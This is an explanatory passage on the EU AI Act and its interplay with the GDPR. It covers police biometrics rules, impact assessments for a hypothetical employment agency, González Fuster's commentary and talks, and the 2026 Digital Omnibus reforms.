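There is no documentary evidence that she influenced these demands. Neither the resolution nor the European Parliament compromise text of June 2021 lists her study among its sources. Two of the main demands, for the moratorium and for compulsory rights assessments, predate the study, which mentions them as part of the committee's draft. Members may well have read the study, since their own committee had requested it, but that does not show what they took from it.

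### Biometrics and the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters examined the proposal in a second study for Parliament, on biometrics (the measurement of bodily or behavioural features such as faces and voices). They argued that EU law focused too much on biometric data that identify people. A camera that tries to detect whether passers-by are angry, for example, can affect their rights without identifying them.

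The final text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) moved partly in this direction. The Commission's draft had required biometric data, by definition, to identify someone, and the final text dropped that requirement. But the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so the police can still use it.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban would therefore probably not cover a system like the Gangs Violence Matrix, which took account of past violence. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet, as Clearview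 did.

The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A national law has to allow this, and the police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. The Act does not ban facial recognition on recorded footage but classes it as high-risk, with its own approval rules.

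These provisions give the police the special rules that González Fuster had asked the EU to consider, and they are binding law rather than ethical guidance. Her warning about exemptions also proved relevant. Police forces must register most high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. Supervisors can see the entries, which partly offsets the secrecy, but people flagged by the software cannot. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but other laws can restrict that right. Most duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect because the EU postponed them in July 2026, a change covered in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the 2024 text, ETIAS and the EU's other large border and police databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

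The AI Act is more permissive about experiments than González Fuster was. Police can test some high-risk systems on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must not harm them, and the police must delete their data afterwards. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so it does little about the secrecy of EU-funded projects.

*AI in law enforcement and criminal justice contexts* (2025), a University of Luxembourg article, observes that the Act adopted some of Parliament's ideas, including human oversight and rights assessments, without tailoring them to criminal procedure. For example, defendants in Europe have the right to question witnesses against them, but EU legislators have not settled whether that right extends to an AI system's developer or source code when the prosecution relies on the system's output.

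## The AI Act and its relation to the GDPR

Most organisations that use AI follow the GDPR when they handle personal data, because they are not police forces. The law firm Freshfields points out that Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. The 2024 version of the Act added only two narrow permissions. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, and some developers may reuse personal data in supervised trials of systems that serve the public interest.

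Legislators wrote the AI Act and the GDPR for different purposes. González Fuster wrote about how the two laws relate in a commentary on the AI Act that she co-edited.

### The 2026 commentary

*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Malgieri, González Fuster et al., 2026) is meant to help people understand the Act and apply it in practice. Hart published the 728-page book on 14 May 2026. González Fuster edited it with Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin, and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection policy. The contributors include academics, practising lawyers and people who helped draft the law.

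*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* groups provisions by theme, unlike traditional legal commentaries, which go through a law article by article. It discusses a provision separately only if it is important or complicated enough. The book's 37 chapters fall into nine parts. The longest part has eleven chapters on high-risk systems, and another five chapters cover the banned practices, including predictive policing. The last part compares the Act with other EU digital laws and opens with chapter 34, "The AI Act and the GDPR", by González Fuster.

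The publisher's contents list gives the chapter's title but no abstract, and there is no known public talk based on it. González Fuster's argument is therefore available only in the book, but the legal problem behind the title is well documented.

### Two laws for one system

The AI Act's basic method is modelled on EU product safety law. Before a company sells a high-risk system, it has to test and document the system and show that the system meets the legal requirements, much as a manufacturer does with a lift. The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, whatever technology they use.

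*Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024* (Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban, 2024) reports that Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament adviser, described the Act as product safety legislation that evolved into a "hybrid". Recalling the negotiations in the Parliament, she said that more negotiators were experts in product safety than in fundamental rights, and that the two groups understood fundamental rights differently.

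The laws also assign responsibility differently. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", which uses it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is usually both a deployer and a controller. The software company is the provider, but it may have few duties under the GDPR if it never receives patients' data.

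Both laws rely on the idea of risk. The GDPR leaves organisations to judge how risky their own use of data is, and people keep their basic rights even when the risk is low. In the AI Act, the legislators decided in advance which uses are high-risk. A system can therefore be high-risk under one law but not the other. AI that controls the safety of an electricity grid is high-risk under the AI Act, but the GDPR does not apply if the system uses no personal data. A fitness app that recommends exercises may face only light duties under the AI Act, while the GDPR treats its large-scale use of health data as high-risk.

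Data protection authorities supervise compliance with the GDPR. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the AI Act gives supervision to national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that takes unsafe products off the market, and to the European Commission's AI Office. A country can make its data protection authority a market surveillance authority under the AI Act as well. But Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority told the Brussels symposium that the AI Act role is completely different and that his organisation has to learn a new regulatory framework.

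Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, found duplicate duties on transparency and record-keeping. They also found it unclear how people can have their data corrected or deleted once a developer has used it to train a complex model. In their view, most of the duties are reasonable in isolation, but together they could slow companies down, especially small ones.

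The European Parliament's industry committee had requested that study with the competitiveness of European AI companies in mind, while González Fuster wrote hers in 2020 for the civil liberties committee. This difference matters when assessing overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR, because dealing with a second authority takes up companies' time but also gives people another place to complain.

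### Two assessments for a public employment agency

The overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR is easiest to see in the assessments that organisations must carry out before they use certain systems. For example, a public employment agency might buy AI software to rank applicants for each vacancy, and its staff might then invite the highest-ranked applicants to an interview. This example does not come from González Fuster's work.

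The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Ranking job applicants by analysing their personal characteristics will normally meet that test, because it can affect whether they find work. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. It requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for most of the listed systems they use. The same duty applies to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

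| | DPIA (GDPR) | FRIA (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency assesses | Its use of applicants' data | Its use of the ranking system |
| Is the system needed? | The agency must assess whether its use of the data is necessary and proportionate | No explicit question |
| Risks | Risks to applicants' rights and freedoms | Likely harm to the people and groups affected |
| Safeguards | Measures to reduce the risks and protect the data | Human oversight, complaints and a plan in case harm occurs |
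| Applicants' views | The agency must ask for them where appropriate | The preamble encourages consultation but does not require it |
| Contact with authorities | The agency must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains | The agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results |
| In force | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 |

If the agency's DPIA already covers something that the FRIA requires, the AI Act lets the agency build on it, and Freshfields expects work on one assessment to help with the other. Graux and colleagues still see duplication and uncertainty, because the two assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervision. They recommend that authorities recognise each other's assessments, and that legislators later streamline the overlapping duties.

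The row on necessity shows why one assessment cannot simply replace the other. In the DPIA, the agency has to consider whether it could match people to jobs with less data or without ranking them. The FRIA starts from the agency's plan to use the system and concentrates on the harm the system could do. If legislators merged the assessments and kept only the FRIA's questions, they would lose the question about necessity, which could stop the project at the outset.

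The AI Act is better than the GDPR at making assessments public. Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft told the symposium that DPIAs are not public, though she thought regulators' interest had made them more rigorous. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a public agency must enter summaries of both assessments in an EU database, and anyone can view the entries for recruitment systems.

The FRIA's scope is narrower than its name suggests. At the symposium, Maryant Fernández Pérez of the European consumer organisation BEUC complained that it leaves out areas that matter to consumers. A private company that ranks applicants with the same software would not normally need a FRIA, although rejected applicants could suffer the same harm. Caroli was still pleased that the duty had survived, because the other negotiating parties had at first rejected it.

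An applicant whom the agency never invites can also use both laws. The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions can help her only if the agency's staff rely heavily on the ranking, as the lender relied on the credit score in the 2023 judgment. The AI Act's right to an explanation can apply even when a person makes the final decision. But the GDPR gives her stronger remedies. Under it, she can complain to the data protection authority and challenge its response in court, sue the agency, and claim compensation. The AI Act lets her complain to the market surveillance authority but gives her no right to compensation.

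The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. IAPP (2026) reported in June that a first draft could appear soon and the final version might follow by the end of the year.

### What González Fuster has said in public

The fullest public record of González Fuster discussing the AI Act comes from the Brussels Privacy Symposium of 8 October 2024, which the Brussels Privacy Hub organised with the Future of Privacy Forum. She closed the day in conversation with Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data.

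González Fuster began by expressing optimism and asked the guest whether he shared it, particularly about the direction of AI regulation in Europe. This is weak evidence of her opinion of the Act, because it was an opening question and Marcu and colleagues do not record her reasons. Her 2020 study was much more critical of EU policy, but she wrote it before the EU had a law on AI.

González Fuster's other main point was that risk is a complicated and sometimes contentious concept, including in the GDPR. Wiewiórowski agreed and called "risk" a false friend, a word that looks the same in different laws but has different meanings. Earlier in the day, Niels van Dijk, her colleague at VUB, had argued that neither court judgments nor official guidelines had explained what a "risk to rights" is, and that "risk" and "rights" come from different legal traditions. He also warned against reducing rights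 to the prevention of harm, since they also exist to limit concentrations of power.

This problem directly affects the right to personal data protection. Article 8 of the EU Charter lets people access their data whether or not anyone is likely to harm them. An applicant can ask the employment agency for a copy of her file out of curiosity. Someone who reads the GDPR like a law that grants protection only above a certain level of risk could come to see her request as a burden without a benefit.

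Most of the other views recorded from the conversation are Wiewiórowski's. He at first doubted that the AI Act would add much but came to value it. He worried that data protection authorities still had no clear role in enforcing it, and he rejected the claim that regulation inherently blocks innovation. The two agreed at the end that the general public also needs to understand the rules.

Much less is known about her other appearances. In June 2024 she discussed the AI Act in a video interview with Estado Diario, a Chilean legal news site. LSTS announced the interview, which is available only in Spanish, but did not summarise her answers. On 23 September 2025 she spoke at the European Parliament in Brussels on the panel "AI Act: Towards Regulatory Coordination". The conference agenda, GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *AI Governance* (2025), lists the other panellists as coming from the Bank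 of Italy, KU Leuven, the AI video company Synthesia and the innovation network EIT Digital, but does not record what any of the panellists said.

### Teaching and research on AI

González Fuster teaches a course on the governance and organisational aspects of AI in the postgraduate programme "AI for the Common Good" at FARI, the Brussels AI institute. She also sits on the institute's academic board.

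From October 2024 to the end of March 2026, she was responsible at VUB for a project with the UN institute UNU-CRIS on how regulators can use regulatory sandboxes to promote responsible AI. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a new system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. The AI Act requires member states to provide them. The subject follows on from her 2020 study, in which she objected to experiments that put fundamental rights at stake. A regulator can spot problems early in a sandbox, but people whose data a company uses there still need protection. IAPP notes that the company must still have a legal basis under the GDPR, and that countries may disagree about when "substantial public interest" justifies using sensitive data.

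She has a smaller role in HARNESS, a project on AI and data-intensive technologies that runs from 2025 to 2028. Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists her as a collaborator, with Paul De Hert and another colleague in charge. She is also one of the principal investigators of TWINVERSE, which aims to help cities become climate-neutral with AI-enhanced "digital twins" (computer models of real places).

Her work on gender is closer to the problem of the employment agency. A one-page abstract of her May 2025 talk, "Digital rights, personal data collection and inferences: the case of gender", appeared that September. The title joins two problems that the law often treats separately: organisations ask people for their gender, and they also infer it from other data.

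To take an example that is not hers, the agency could delete the gender field from its application form, as the judgment on French train tickets might encourage. The software could still pick up signs of gender from first names, part-time work or career breaks, and rank women lower. Its inferences about an identifiable applicant are generally personal data too, so the GDPR applies. But the GDPR does not include gender in the categories of data it gives extra protection, the gap she had identified in 2020. Deleting the field also makes it harder for the agency to check whether the software treats women fairly.

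### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It put the changes to the AI Act in one proposal, and those to the GDPR and several other digital laws in another. By December 2026, only the AI Act proposal had become law.

Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act in June 2026. The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postpones most duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the European research project ALFIE, adds that the changes reduce the duties of smaller organisations and extend the bans to AI-generated child sexual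 abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent.

Applicants to the employment agency will therefore rely mainly on the GDPR for protection for at least another year. This period could be longer if the agency already uses its software, because the 2024 text gave public bodies until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the reform from the opposite position. She considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and called the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU had mainly given itself more time. The commentary came out only a few weeks before Parliament's vote, and its editors report such changes on a companion website.

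The GDPR proposal is more controversial. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. Suppose the employment agency replaces applicants' names with numbers, keeps the key, and sends the files to its software supplier. The supplier could argue that the files are not personal data for it, so the GDPR does not restrict what it does with them.

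The Commission presented the change as a clarification based on recent case law. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and Wiewiórowski's office disagreed (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They found that it went against the Court of Justice's decisions and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", and urged legislators to reject it.

In 2015, long before this proposal, González Fuster warned that a weak GDPR could weaken the fundamental right itself. That danger is greatest in the definition of personal data, because it determines when the right applies. The Court of Justice could still interpret the Charter more broadly than the GDPR, but it has often relied on data protection legislation to work out what the Charter protects.

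The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes, as the agency did. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaign groups have called this a "blanket permission" and that the political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before any of this becomes law.

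The right of access is also under discussion and is the subject of González Fuster's new research network, MoveDataMove. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported on 17 November on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

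González Fuster does not appear to have commented publicly on the Digital Omnibus. The recent publications and talks on her VUB profile include nothing about it. But she is a member of EU-Digiframe, which LSTS describes as a project on redesigning the EU's digital legal framework, with attention to technology, the market and fundamental rights.
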